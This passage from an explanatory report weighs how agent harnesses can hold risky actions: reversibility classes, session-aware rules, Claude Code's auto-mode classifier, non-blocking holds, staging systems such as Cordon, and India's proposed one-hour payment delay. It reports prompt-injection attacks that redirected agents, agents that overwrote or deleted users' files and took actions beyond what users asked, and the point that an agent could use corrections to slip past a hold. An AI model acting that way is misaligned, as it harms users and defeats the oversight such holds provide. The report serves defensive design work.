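|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Listing the changes ready for the next saved version | Run it |
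| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, and the user or agent can put it back before any outsider sees the change | Saving a new version of the project | Run it, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes ready for the next saved version | Ask each time |
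| R4, irreversible | Nobody can take back the result or make up for it | Overwriting records in a database | Never run it without explicit permission |

Their software stops for R2, R3 and R4 actions, and treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. A harness that used this software to trigger delays would hold the actions in those three classes.

The researchers also tried to undo some of these actions, and the results didn't always match the labels. Saving a version in Git was labeled restorable, but when the agent saved one while merging two lines of work, the documented undo command lost the record that a merge was under way. Overwriting a database record was labeled irreversible, but a copy of the old value was enough to restore it, provided nobody had changed it since.

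When a colleague had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole earlier version erased the colleague's work in every test. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the browser. Reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and drafts in a rich-text editor were lost in all three. A harness therefore can't determine from a "close tab" request alone whether the action will destroy an unsaved draft.

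Backups can move some actions out of the held classes, but in the recorded runs, simulated backups of private files removed only one of the 1,904 harmless stops. This was because few calls changed files in a way that a backup could cover.

### What narrow and broad rules would have caught

The recordings also include 949 runs in which testers planted malicious instructions where the agent would come across them. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and in 29 of the 47 the researchers could link the success to a particular action. They checked which rules would have stopped that action. The last row of the table adds a uniform delay for comparison.

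| Rule | Harmless calls stopped, of 8,761 | Share | Attack actions stopped, of 29 | 200-call run with 30-second holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 12.4% | 9 | 22 minutes |
| Anything that changes something | 1,895 | 21.6% | 18 | 32 minutes |
| Session-aware rule | 1,904 | 21.7% | 29 | 32 minutes |
| Every call | 8,761 | 100% | 29 | 110 minutes |

The narrow rule delays fewer actions but misses more than two thirds of the attack actions. It stopped all six in banking but none of the 14 in workplace chat. A rule written for large payments can easily miss a message that discloses private information.

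Once the agent has read any data, the session-aware rule treats every call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It covered 11 more attack actions than the rule that stops every change, while stopping only nine more harmless actions. Most of the extra protection therefore came from remembering earlier actions rather than from stopping more often.

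However, all 11 extra cases depend on how the session-aware rule classifies web browsing. The rule counts opening a web page as a possible way of sending data out, because the address itself can contain data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the rule stopped only 18 attack actions, the same number as the simpler rule. If an operator's agent browses the web constantly, the rule might also stop many more harmless actions than it did in these recordings.

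The study has other limitations. It is a preprint, and all the recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The perfect score excludes 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to a particular action. The attacks came from outsiders, and an agent's own mistakes may involve different actions. Nobody was present to respond to the stops. If someone had cancelled one in five of the held attack actions, the session-aware rule would have prevented about six of the 29.

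The number of interruptions matters to users as well as the total time. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, 312 would have finished without a hold under the narrow rule and 119 under the session-aware rule. Most customer-service tasks would therefore include at least one hold under either rule.

In the earlier cost example, holding the two riskiest calls for a minute each prevented about $10 of losses per run, and each minute's wait cost $1. A rule that includes both of those calls can hold ten calls, or 5% of the run, before the waits cost more than they save. The broad rule, which holds 22% of calls, would cost about $43 in waits, so it would make sense only if mistakes were more expensive or waiting were cheaper. In an unattended run where a minute's wait costs one cent, for example, the same holds would cost 43 cents.

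### Damage from ordinary file changes

Agents also cause damage without an attacker. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 44% involved writing to files, 39% involved deleting them and 17% involved leaking secrets. Agents replaced working code with placeholder text, for instance, or emptied files. A selective delay that held only deletions and outgoing data would miss the file writes, which are the largest category.

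Holding every file write would delay most of what a coding agent does, often unnecessarily. Among the reports where the outcome was known, 31% of the harm was easy to repair, 29% took considerable effort, and 40% was permanent, sometimes because the user hadn't yet saved a version of the work. Harm from a write can fall into any of these groups, depending on whether an earlier copy exists. These percentages cover only incidents that people chose to report, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all the mistakes agents make with files.

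Some harm also comes from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own but complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent not to publish a price list, and the agent moves the list into a folder whose contents appear automatically on the company's website. The move looks harmless and reversible, so a harness that checks only the move would let it through. Waghmare and Sufi's session-aware rule covers one such combination, reading data and then sending something out, but other combinations would need other rules.

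### How a harness sorts actions

The simplest method is a fixed label for each kind of action. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a research prototype from Microsoft in which developers choose one of three labels:

- "Always irreversible", such as uploading a file. The agent asks the user for approval.
- "Never irreversible", such as scrolling a page. The agent goes ahead.
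- "Maybe irreversible", such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular click and decides whether to ask.

The middle label is needed because a click can open a menu or pay a bill. The other two save time because the harness doesn't need to call a model for actions such as scrolling.

Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each, with tasks that included ordering a pizza. Six thought adding an item to the cart was too low-risk to need approval. Four endorsed requiring approval for payments. Two thought the number of requests was about right, and another two preferred more requests than strictly necessary, in case the agent skipped an important one. Users can therefore disagree about whether a given action should be held. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how often the language model misjudged an action.

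A harness can also rely on hints from each tool's developer. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as interacting with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools and found comparable hints for 481 of them. For 118 of the 481, about a quarter, the class based on the hints differed from the one in the registry.

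Only some of those disagreements, covering 61 tools, would change whether a delay holds an action. A delay that relied on the hints would let 20 tools run that the registry would hold, and would hold 41 that the registry would let run. The hints also can't mark an action as one that someone could compensate for.

These 61 cases are errors only if the registry is right. The registry is a draft that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed a selection of tools, only 75 of 148 ratings matched it. The biggest disagreement was over the restorable class, where all 31 tools would run under the registry but Sufi moved 30 of them to classes that require a stop. The review isn't a reliable standard either, because Sufi approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had suggested them.

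People seem to agree more readily about what a tool does than about whether someone can undo it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labelled 120 tools by the kind of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the effects reached beyond the user. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 to 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled 100 tools it hadn't seen. It matched the people on the main kind of action for 90% of them and on effects beyond the user for 87%, although Yan had deliberately included ambiguous tools. It may therefore be easier to sort actions by whether they affect anyone beyond the user than by whether they can be undone.

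All these labels apply to tools or kinds of action, so an email tool gets the same label whether it sends a lunch invitation or a signed contract. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a classifier to judge many calls individually. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check file reads, file searches, or edits inside the project folder, which users can review later. It checks most other calls, including system commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's calls, so it can compare the agent's next action with the user's request.

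The classifier first decides quickly whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it looks at the same information again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

### What sorting errors cost

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 calls from its employees' use of Claude Code and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The last two rows of the table apply the false-positive rates to a 200-call run, assuming they hold for every call.

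| | Quick check alone | Quick check, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False positives: harmless calls flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives: real dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives: artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Harmless holds in a 200-call run | 17 | About 1 |
| Time those holds add, at 30 seconds each | 8.5 minutes | 24 seconds |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the harmless holds, but it also lowers the share of real dangerous actions that the classifier flags from 93% to 83%, a loss of about a ninth of the protection. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

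In the cost example, adding the reasoning stage is worthwhile because it avoids a lot of needless waiting, even though it misses a few more mistakes. Mistakes in the two riskiest calls cost an average of $50 per run. The quick check alone would prevent about $9.30 of that, but its holds on harmless actions would cost $17. With the reasoning stage, the holds would prevent about $8.30 and cost 80 cents.

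The quick check becomes the better choice when a single mistake could ruin the operator. If each risky call could cause a loss of $500,000 instead of $5,000, the quick check would prevent about $930 in losses per run and the full classifier about $830. The $100 difference far exceeds the $16 cost of the quick check's additional waiting. An operator could use the full classifier for most work and the quick check for an agent with access to a company's live database.

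This kind of classifier flags actions that the user probably didn't authorise, whereas a reversibility rule flags actions that would be hard to undo. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite the project's history. A rule that held every such overwrite would have held that one, along with all the overwrites that users had requested.

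Anthropic's classifier also blocks the actions it flags instead of delaying them. When it flags a harmless action, the agent usually has to try again or find another way, so a short hold could be the milder response. But blocking is much safer when the action is dangerous. It would prevent 83 of every 100 real dangerous actions, while holding the flagged actions would prevent only about 17 if someone cancels one in five of them. It therefore makes sense to block actions that are almost certainly unwanted, and delay those that are probably fine but would do serious damage if they weren't.

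Figures from daily use suggest that the 0.4% false-positive rate is realistic for coding. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto include at least one block. If a typical session has about 40 actions, a 0.4% rate would cause at least one unnecessary block in about 15% of sessions, which is in the same range. The rate may be quite different for customer-service agents.

### Whether people catch what the harness holds

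Sorting actions by risk only determines which ones a person gets the chance to stop. To see how well people use that chance, Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

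Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also published the result in an announcement promoting auto mode. Even so, the gap is too large for moderate changes in the testers' behaviour to close.

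The earlier calculations assumed that someone catches 20% of held mistakes. If only 13.6% are caught, a hold that costs $1 is worthwhile only if the possible loss exceeds about $1,500, instead of $1,000.

The results also allow a rough comparison between asking about every command and asking only about flagged ones. Of the 143 commands the testers refused, auto mode would have flagged 137 and allowed six. If the software had asked only about flagged commands, and the testers had reacted the same way, they would still have stopped 96% of the commands they refused and would have been spared most of the harmless prompts. This is some of the best available evidence for selective review, although it applies to obviously dangerous commands, which are the easiest to sort.

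People might also pay more attention if the prompts were rarer. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. If 0.8% of calls were held, a user would take about 31 runs of 200 calls each to see 50 holds, compared with just over one run if 22% were held.

Suppose a user catches 17% of held mistakes under a selective delay and 5% under a uniform one. The selective delay then prevents more harm if it covers at least about 30% of what the uniform delay covers. Even Waghmare and Sufi's narrow rule, which stopped nine of 29 attack actions (31%), would just reach that level. But the fall from 17% to 5% doesn't show that rarer prompts would keep people alert. The testers who had seen 50 prompts had also been working longer, so they may just have been tired. Anthropic didn't compare people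 who received frequent prompts with people who received rare ones.

Yan's experiment gives a reason for doubt. In it, 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

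The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the participants who used them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. Those participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so gaps in the rules weren't the main cause. They saw fewer requests but approved more of the unwanted ones. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

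This result means that a designer can't assume people will use the time saved on harmless actions to look harder at the risky ones. Very rare holds could still help. Eleven prompts in 18 actions is a lot, and someone who has just written a rule may feel they have already made the difficult decision. The groups also differed in other ways, so the number of prompts may not explain the result.

Data from real use are more encouraging for selective checks as a whole. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, with a model grading the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap. Auto mode also blocks some actions outright, so the lower rate doesn't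 show that people became more attentive.

The content of a review screen may matter as much as how often it interrupts the user. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a review screen that restates the user's original goal and explains the consequences of the pending action. With this screen, people understood the situation better and decided faster than with a log containing the same evidence. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

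All these studies of attention used prompts, and people may respond differently to a delay. Since a held action goes ahead even if nobody looks, people might catch fewer than 13.6% of dangerous commands. On the other hand, clicking "approve" is the quickest way to dismiss a prompt but doesn't shorten a delay, so users may as well spend the time reading. None of the studies measured which effect is stronger.

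## Holding an action while the agent keeps working

Most held actions are harmless, so stopping the agent for each one mostly wastes time. A non-blocking hold lets the agent keep working during the delay. Suppose the freelance designer asks her agent to correct the March invoice, email it to the client, enter the new amount in her accounts and draft the April invoice. The harness puts the email in a queue with a one-minute timer, and the agent moves on to the accounts. Unless the designer cancels the email, the harness sends it when the minute is up, while the agent works on something else.

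### Which holds lengthen a task

A diagram of the task can show which steps a hold would delay. Each step is a box, and an arrow runs from one box to another wherever the second step needs the first. Arrows run from correcting the invoice to emailing it and to updating the accounts. Another runs from updating the accounts to the April draft, which needs the new balance. No arrow leaves the email, because no later step needs it.

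If the agent takes one step at a time, it might spend 60 seconds on the correction, 3 on the email, 90 on the accounts and 120 on the April draft. Without a hold, it finishes after 273 seconds. With a one-minute hold, the email is sent after 123 seconds and the agent still finishes after 273. The hold could last up to three and a half minutes without making the task longer.

Now suppose the accounts entry has to include the exact time the email went out. This adds an arrow from the email to the accounts, so the agent can't continue until the hold ends, and the task takes 333 seconds. The email is now on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. Nielsen recommends basing progress displays on this path, because an agent that has finished 80 of 100 steps may still have most of the work left. A hold lengthens a task only if it is on the critical path or lasts long enough to make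 its own branch the longest.

The order of the steps also affects how long the task takes. If the agent sent the email last, the task would end a minute later. An agent can therefore save time by requesting held actions early, but it then requests them before doing the rest of the work, which might reveal a mistake.

The same holds can add very different amounts of time to different tasks. The earlier 200-call run takes ten minutes without delays. Suppose 20 of those calls send emails and the harness holds each email for 30 seconds.

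| When the agent sends the emails | Run time with blocking holds | Run time with non-blocking holds |
|---|---|---|
| All at the end, and no step needs another email to have gone out | 20 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| Throughout the run, and each email must go out before the next step | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |

If the emails come at the end, their holds overlap and only the last one adds any time. But if each email must go out before the next step can start, the agent has to wait through every hold, so making the holds non-blocking saves no time.

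Overlapping holds also leave less time to read each email. A supervisor would have less than 90 seconds for all 20 emails at the end of the run, or about four seconds each, compared with 30 seconds each when they arrive one by one. To give the supervisor 30 seconds per email again, the system would have to hold the whole batch for ten minutes, which brings the run back to about 20 minutes. But the agent could start another task during the hold, so throughput needn't fall.

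### A precedent from file systems

Programs have a similar problem when they save data, because writing to a disk is slow. A synchronous file system makes the program wait until the data is safely stored. An asynchronous one lets the program continue and writes the data a few seconds later. If the power fails before the data is written, the computer may lose an order that a customer has already seen confirmed.

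*Rethink the Sync* (Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to avoid most of this trade-off. It argues that the guarantee matters to people and computers outside the machine, not to the program. The paper's Linux file system, xsyncfs, lets the program continue at once, while the operating system holds back any screen or network output that depends on unsaved data until that data is on the disk. The paper calls this "external synchrony".

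To do this, the operating system has to track which programs depend on unsaved data. When a program changes a file, the system marks that program as dependent. Any other program that reads the file, or receives a message from the first program, gets the same mark. If the system can't track some kind of interaction, it blocks the program until the data is stored. The system normally writes to the disk every five seconds, but it writes immediately if any output is waiting.

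Nightingale and colleagues compared xsyncfs with an asynchronous file system, which is fast but unprotected, and with a synchronous one set up to survive a power failure.

| Test | xsyncfs compared with no protection | xsyncfs compared with making the program wait |
|---|---|---|
| Creating, changing and deleting thousands of small files | Within 7% | Over 100 times faster |
| Unpacking and building the Apache web server | Within 3% | Over 11 times faster |
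| Running a busy web server | Within 8% | 7% faster |

The web server was meant to be a hard case, because every reply leaves the machine and may have to wait. Even so, xsyncfs added no more than 33 milliseconds to the average request. In a fourth test, a MySQL database with one client processed three times as many orders with xsyncfs as with an asynchronous file system. With 32 clients the advantage disappeared, because MySQL could then group the clients' orders into shared disk writes itself.

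The researchers also cut the power to a computer while it was reporting each completed write to a second machine. With xsyncfs, the computer kept all the data it had reported as written. With the conventional file system, it did so only on the slow, fully protected setting.

These results show that a system can protect outsiders while the program inside keeps working, but the 3% to 8% figures don't apply to agents. A disk write takes milliseconds and almost always succeeds, so xsyncfs never has to undo a program's later work. When a person cancels an agent's email, some of the work the agent did in the meantime may be wrong. Speculator, an earlier system from the same group, could restore a program to a saved state after a wrong guess. The group left that feature out of xsyncfs because it slowed the computer substantially.

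The dependency tracking is easier to transfer. If an agent tells the designer "I've emailed the client" while the email is still in the queue, that report depends on something that hasn't happened. The harness should hold the report back, or change it to "the email leaves in 40 seconds". The harness should also hold a second email that begins "As I wrote earlier" until the first one is sent, and cancel both if the designer cancels the first.

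Research on crash recovery addresses a related problem, known as "output commit". Before a system sends a message to the outside world, it has to save the state from which it sends the message. Otherwise, after a crash it may restart from an older state, with no record of a message that someone has already received. This research goes back to at least the 1980s, and Nightingale and colleagues took from it the idea of judging a system by its visible output. The same problem arises when an operator restores an agent from a saved copy. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with persistent memory, describes failures in which a restarted agent repeats an irreversible action, such as a payment. The harness therefore needs a lasting record of which held actions have left the queue. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, if the record doesn't show whether an action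 took effect, the software won't repeat the action until it has evidence of what happened.

### Systems that stage or undo an agent's actions

Since 2024, several research groups have built similar protections for agents. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, let an agent act first and a person judge the result afterwards, on the view that checking an outcome is often easier than checking the code that will produce it. This requires a way to undo the action. For a database, GoEX offers two:

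- It can leave the changes uncommitted until the user accepts or rejects them. The database then guarantees that it can restore the earlier state.
- It can make the changes at once and ask a language model to write a command that reverses them. GoEX first tries the command on a small imitation of the database, but the reversal can still go wrong.

Leaving the changes uncommitted is close to a hold, and anyone else who needs the same records may have to wait. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this option has a "higher performance overhead" but don't measure it. GoEX can't undo a sent email, so it limits the possible damage by giving the agent access only to the services that the user's request mentions. An agent asked to send a Slack message doesn't get the password for the bank account, but it can still send the message to the wrong person.

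Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) pairs each operation with another that compensates for it. If an agent books a hotel and then can't get a flight, it cancels the hotel. The agent can keep working without holding the booking, but the hotel may charge a fee and someone there has already seen the booking. Fokou's *PARALLAX* (2026) saves the state before a destructive step so that the system can restore it. In the main evaluation, the default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but the evaluation doesn't show how much time saving the state takes. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offer any way to roll back.

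*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to external synchrony. It treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes a private copy of the files, and its messages wait in an "effect outbox". Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the files and messages together, so it can catch harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as posting a summary of a log that contains a secret key.

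Cordon intercepted the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows designed to go wrong, while adapted versions of existing defences intercepted it in 14. Cordon also undid local changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the length of a hold.

Tasks took 24.6% to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. They also used 23.6% to 28.4% fewer tokens, so they may have been faster because the agents wrote less. These results suggest that staging needn't slow an agent down, but they exclude time spent waiting for a person's approval, so they don't measure how much time a hold would add.

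### Guessing how the hold will end

If the next step needs the result of the held action, the agent can still continue by predicting that result. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to speed up agents that are waiting for a slow model or service. A faster model predicts the response, and the agent starts the next step using that prediction. The agent keeps the work if the prediction was right; otherwise it discards the work and continues as if no prediction had been made.

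In chess games between two copies of GPT-5, a faster version of the model guessed three options for each move while the slower version was still thinking. One of the three was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time on average over five runs. In simulated online shopping, models correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls the agent would need.

Looking one step ahead can save at most half the time, because at best two steps run in the time of one. If guessing takes no time and succeeds with probability p, the fraction of time saved over a long run is p/(1 + p). At the accuracy measured in chess, the saving would be 35%. The actual saving was smaller, partly because guessing takes time and some correct guesses led to positions that needed little thought.

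Guessing how a hold will end should be much easier than guessing a chess move. In the earlier example, one action in 200 is wrong and someone stops one mistake in five. If people cancel nothing else, they cancel one held action in 1,000. An agent that always assumes the action will go ahead would be right 99.9% of the time, and would guess 20 holds in a row correctly 98% of the time.

The result of the action can be much harder to guess. An agent can safely assume that a folder will soon be gone and plan accordingly, but it can't guess the confirmation number of a flight it hasn't booked or a client's answer to an email it hasn't sent. In the earlier example, each email had to go out before the next step. The agent can still prepare that step during the hold if it only needs to know that the email will go out, but it has to wait if it needs the reply.

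For actions inside a computer, the agent can sometimes get the real result early by running the action in an isolated copy. *AOSpec* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines this with guesses about what a tool will return. Before using the result, the system checks that the agent chose the predicted action and that the files still match the state the copy started from. On recorded runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it saved 11.8% of the total time if the model took 20 milliseconds to write each token, and 32.5% if it took 1 millisecond. Faster models gained more because waiting for tools took up most of their runs.

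AOSpec could reduce the time agents lose to some enforced delays, though it wasn't designed for them. During a hold on a large change to a project's files, the harness could make the change in a copy and let the agent continue there. If nobody cancels the change, the copy replaces the original; otherwise, the harness discards the copy. This would take extra computing, but while AOSpec normally runs up to eight copies and five guessed results at once, a hold would need only one copy, because the change is much more likely to go ahead than to be cancelled.

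Both methods exclude the actions for which a hold is most useful. Ye and colleagues require that a wrong guess have no visible effect outside the system, or that the system can reverse the effect. AOSpec handles only actions whose effects its copies can contain. An agent can prepare the next email during a hold, but it can't send that email based on a guess.

### Starting work before the user approves the plan

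Nielsen makes a similar argument about plans. Before a long run, the agent would show the user a "run contract" with the expected time, the maximum cost and what the agent won't do. If producing the contract takes more than a second, the user's attention may already be elsewhere, so the agent should start without waiting for an answer and hold only destructive steps. Nielsen thinks finishing sooner every time is worth "some wasted tokens from time to time".

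The same reasoning applies to questions that come up during the run. Nielsen would have the agent continue with a reasonable default if it can, and apply the user's answer later. Only a question that completely blocks the work would justify an immediate notification.

He offers no measurements, but a rough calculation supports him. Suppose a user takes ten minutes to look at a plan and rejects 39% of plans, the share that Claude Code users rejected in Anthropic's data. If each rejection wastes all ten minutes of work, starting early wastes an average of 3.9 minutes of agent time per task, or about 43 cents at the 11 cents a minute from the earlier pricing example. Waiting for approval would delay every accepted task by ten minutes. Starting early is better unless the user's time is worth very little or the early work is hard to undo.

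### Work wasted after a cancellation

When someone cancels a held action, the agent has to discard whatever it built on that action. If people cancel one in 1,000 held actions, about 2% of runs with 20 holds would include a cancellation. Even if the agent had to discard all ten minutes of work in each of those runs, the average loss would be 12 seconds per run, compared with the nine and a half minutes that non-blocking holds save when the emails come at the end.

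Finding everything that depends on a cancelled action can be harder than redoing the action. If the designer cancels the invoice email because the rate is wrong, the same wrong rate may already be in her accounts and in the April draft. A harness that only removes the email from the queue leaves both errors in place. Cordon records which results led to which changes, and a harness could use such a record to find the errors. Without one, the agent should at least learn why the user cancelled and recheck its work.

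### Held actions that go out of date

While an email waits in the queue, the facts it relies on can change, and the agent is unlikely to notice by itself. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on several agents working on shared data, points out that a value stays in an agent's working text as the agent first read it, so the agent keeps using that value after someone else has changed the original.

The agent can also make its own held action outdated. While updating the accounts, it might discover that the invoice lists the wrong number of hours and correct the file, but the queued email would still have the old PDF attached. The agent therefore needs permission to withdraw its own held actions. Another advantage of non-blocking holds is that the agent's later work can reveal a mistake that no person would have spotted. A replacement email should start a new hold, or an agent could use corrections to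 get around the delay.

Rechecking the facts when the hold ends, as suggested earlier for share purchases, helps only if the harness checks the right things. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to put a new version of some data into use because the data has passed its checks. The version number changes if someone then adds an audit note, which leaves the data fit for use, but it also changes if the data fails a later check and is no longer safe to use. A harness that looks only at the version number would stop the action in both cases, while one that checks whether the data still meets the requirements would stop it only in the second.

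AOSpec uses the stricter kind of check and discards its copies after any change to the files. That is reasonable when a false alarm only means running a command again. With an email that has already been held, each false alarm could mean holding it again and interrupting the user again.

### Conflicts with other people's changes

The longer an agent works on a private copy, the more likely it is that someone else changes the original. If the harness then replaces the original with the copy, it erases that person's work. The same thing can happen when a user cancels and the harness restores an old snapshot, as Waghmare and Sufi found in their file tests. They also tried two safer methods:

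- Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit kept the colleague's work in every test, but it left the agent's mistake in place for a person to sort out.
- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's work when the two had changed different paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, the software left the decision to a person.

Databases had the same problem. After an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table restored the database to its exact starting state but lost the new row. A designer therefore can't judge a rollback only by whether it restores the starting state. These were small tests with prepared files, and the changes came one after another. Edits made during a rollback could cause further conflicts.

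Shorter holds and smaller batches make conflicts less likely. Locking the files during the hold prevents conflicts, but then the agent's colleagues have to wait instead of the agent.

### Tasks made mostly of outward steps

Non-blocking holds help most when an agent does a lot of private work between outward actions. A coding agent can edit and test for an hour before it publishes anything, but an agent in a workplace chat has much less to do in private. In Waghmare and Sufi's recordings, a broad rule would have stopped 41% of the chat agent's harmless calls. At that rate, a 200-call run would include 82 holds. If each lasted 30 seconds and the next step always needed the result, the holds would add 41 minutes to a ten-minute run, even if the agent were free to do other work.

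The web server test of xsyncfs had a mild version of this problem. In most tests, xsyncfs gained speed by putting off disk writes until output was waiting, but it gained nothing this way on the web server because output was almost always waiting.

Holds matter more in fast conversations than in slow ones. If an agent negotiates a delivery date by email and the supplier takes three hours to answer, a 30-second hold on each message makes no practical difference. A customer in a live chat notices every such hold, because the reply itself is being held. Meanwhile, the agent could research the customer's likely next question, but the customer would still be waiting for the answer to the last one. For such tasks, the operator can save time only by shortening the holds or using fewer of them, for instance by holding refunds and changes of address but not ordinary replies.

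## Payment delays limited to risky transfers

Banks also have to choose between delaying every transfer and delaying only a few. Money sent through an instant payment system can reach another account within seconds, and victims of fraud rarely get much of it back. Regulators in several countries have responded by allowing, requiring or proposing delays on some transfers while leaving the rest instant.

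The fraud resembles an agent failure in which the agent follows malicious instructions planted on a web page. In *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, reports that criminals now rarely take over accounts, and most persuade the account holder to send the money, for instance by posing as a relative in trouble. Banks call this "authorised push payment" fraud, because a real customer has approved the transfer. The misled agent also has valid permissions, so the harness can't detect the problem by checking them.

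### A one-hour hold above ₹10,000

In its April 2026 paper, RBI asked for comments on several possible safeguards, including a selective delay. When an individual or small firm sent more than ₹10,000 (a little over $100) to another account, the payer's bank would provisionally debit the payer's account and wait an hour before sending the money. The payer could cancel for any reason during that hour. If the transfer looked unusual, the bank could also explain its suspicion and ask the payer to confirm.

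The RBI gives two reasons for the one-hour delay. Scammers depend on urgency and constant pressure, and a pause gives the victim a chance to think or call someone. The first hour after a fraudulent payment is also when banks have the best chance of stopping the money before scammers move it to other accounts.

Several kinds of payment would have stayed instant:

- payments to merchants, whom banks and payment companies have already vetted
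- recurring payments that the customer has set up
- cheques, which the delay wouldn't have covered
- any single transfer that the payer marks as urgent, and any payee on the payer's approved list

RBI's proposed delay would apply to every payee the customer hasn't put on the approved list, including a cousin who has received money every month for years. Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* (2026) and Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026) both describe it as applying to new payees, a limit that isn't in RBI's text.

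Delaying only payments to new payees would affect fewer people, but Moneylife points out that scammers already talk victims into adding an account in advance so the later payment looks routine. RBI acknowledges a similar weakness in the approved list: a scammer could persuade the victim to use it to skip the delay. A harness can avoid part of this problem by letting only the user, not the agent, add exceptions.

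### What the threshold would cover

The case for the ₹10,000 threshold is that payments above it make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the value. RBI takes these figures from the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, which received 2.8 million reports of digital payment fraud in 2025, with losses of about ₹229 billion. For another safeguard, RBI considered a threshold of ₹50,000, and payments above that make up nearly 92% of the value.

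RBI gives no year for these shares. The table assumes that they hold for 2025.

| Size of payment | Share of reported cases | Share of value | Value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ₹50,000 | At most about 34% | Nearly 92% | ₹211 billion |
| ₹10,000 to ₹50,000 | At least about 11% | About 6.5% | ₹15 billion |
| Below ₹10,000 | About 55% | About 1.5% | ₹3.4 billion |

The case shares in the top two rows are limits, because RBI doesn't count the cases above ₹50,000. At ₹50,000 or less per case, ₹15 billion in losses requires at least 298,000 cases, or about 11% of the total. The larger payments can therefore account for at most 34% of cases.

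The average loss is about ₹179,000 in cases above the ₹10,000 threshold and ₹2,200 in cases below it, so a rule that ignores more than half of the cases can still cover almost all the money. But a value threshold favors people who had a lot to lose. Someone who loses ₹8,000 may suffer more than a wealthier person who loses ₹80,000, yet the delay would not apply to the ₹8,000 transfer.

Compensation may suit those smaller losses better. Mint's *Digital fraud* (2026) describes rules that RBI adopted in June 2026, which let a victim who loses up to ₹50,000 recover 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is less, once in a lifetime. Repaying 85% of every loss below ₹10,000 would cost at most about ₹2.9 billion a year, and no honest customer would have to wait. Similarly, an operator can let an agent's actions through when mistakes would be minor, and pay for any repairs.

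The 98.5% figure measures how much past fraud would have been delayed, not how much would have been prevented. RBI does not estimate how many victims would cancel within the hour. Scammers had no reason to avoid the threshold when that fraud took place, and the exemptions would let some of those payments through without a delay.

### The number of people who would wait

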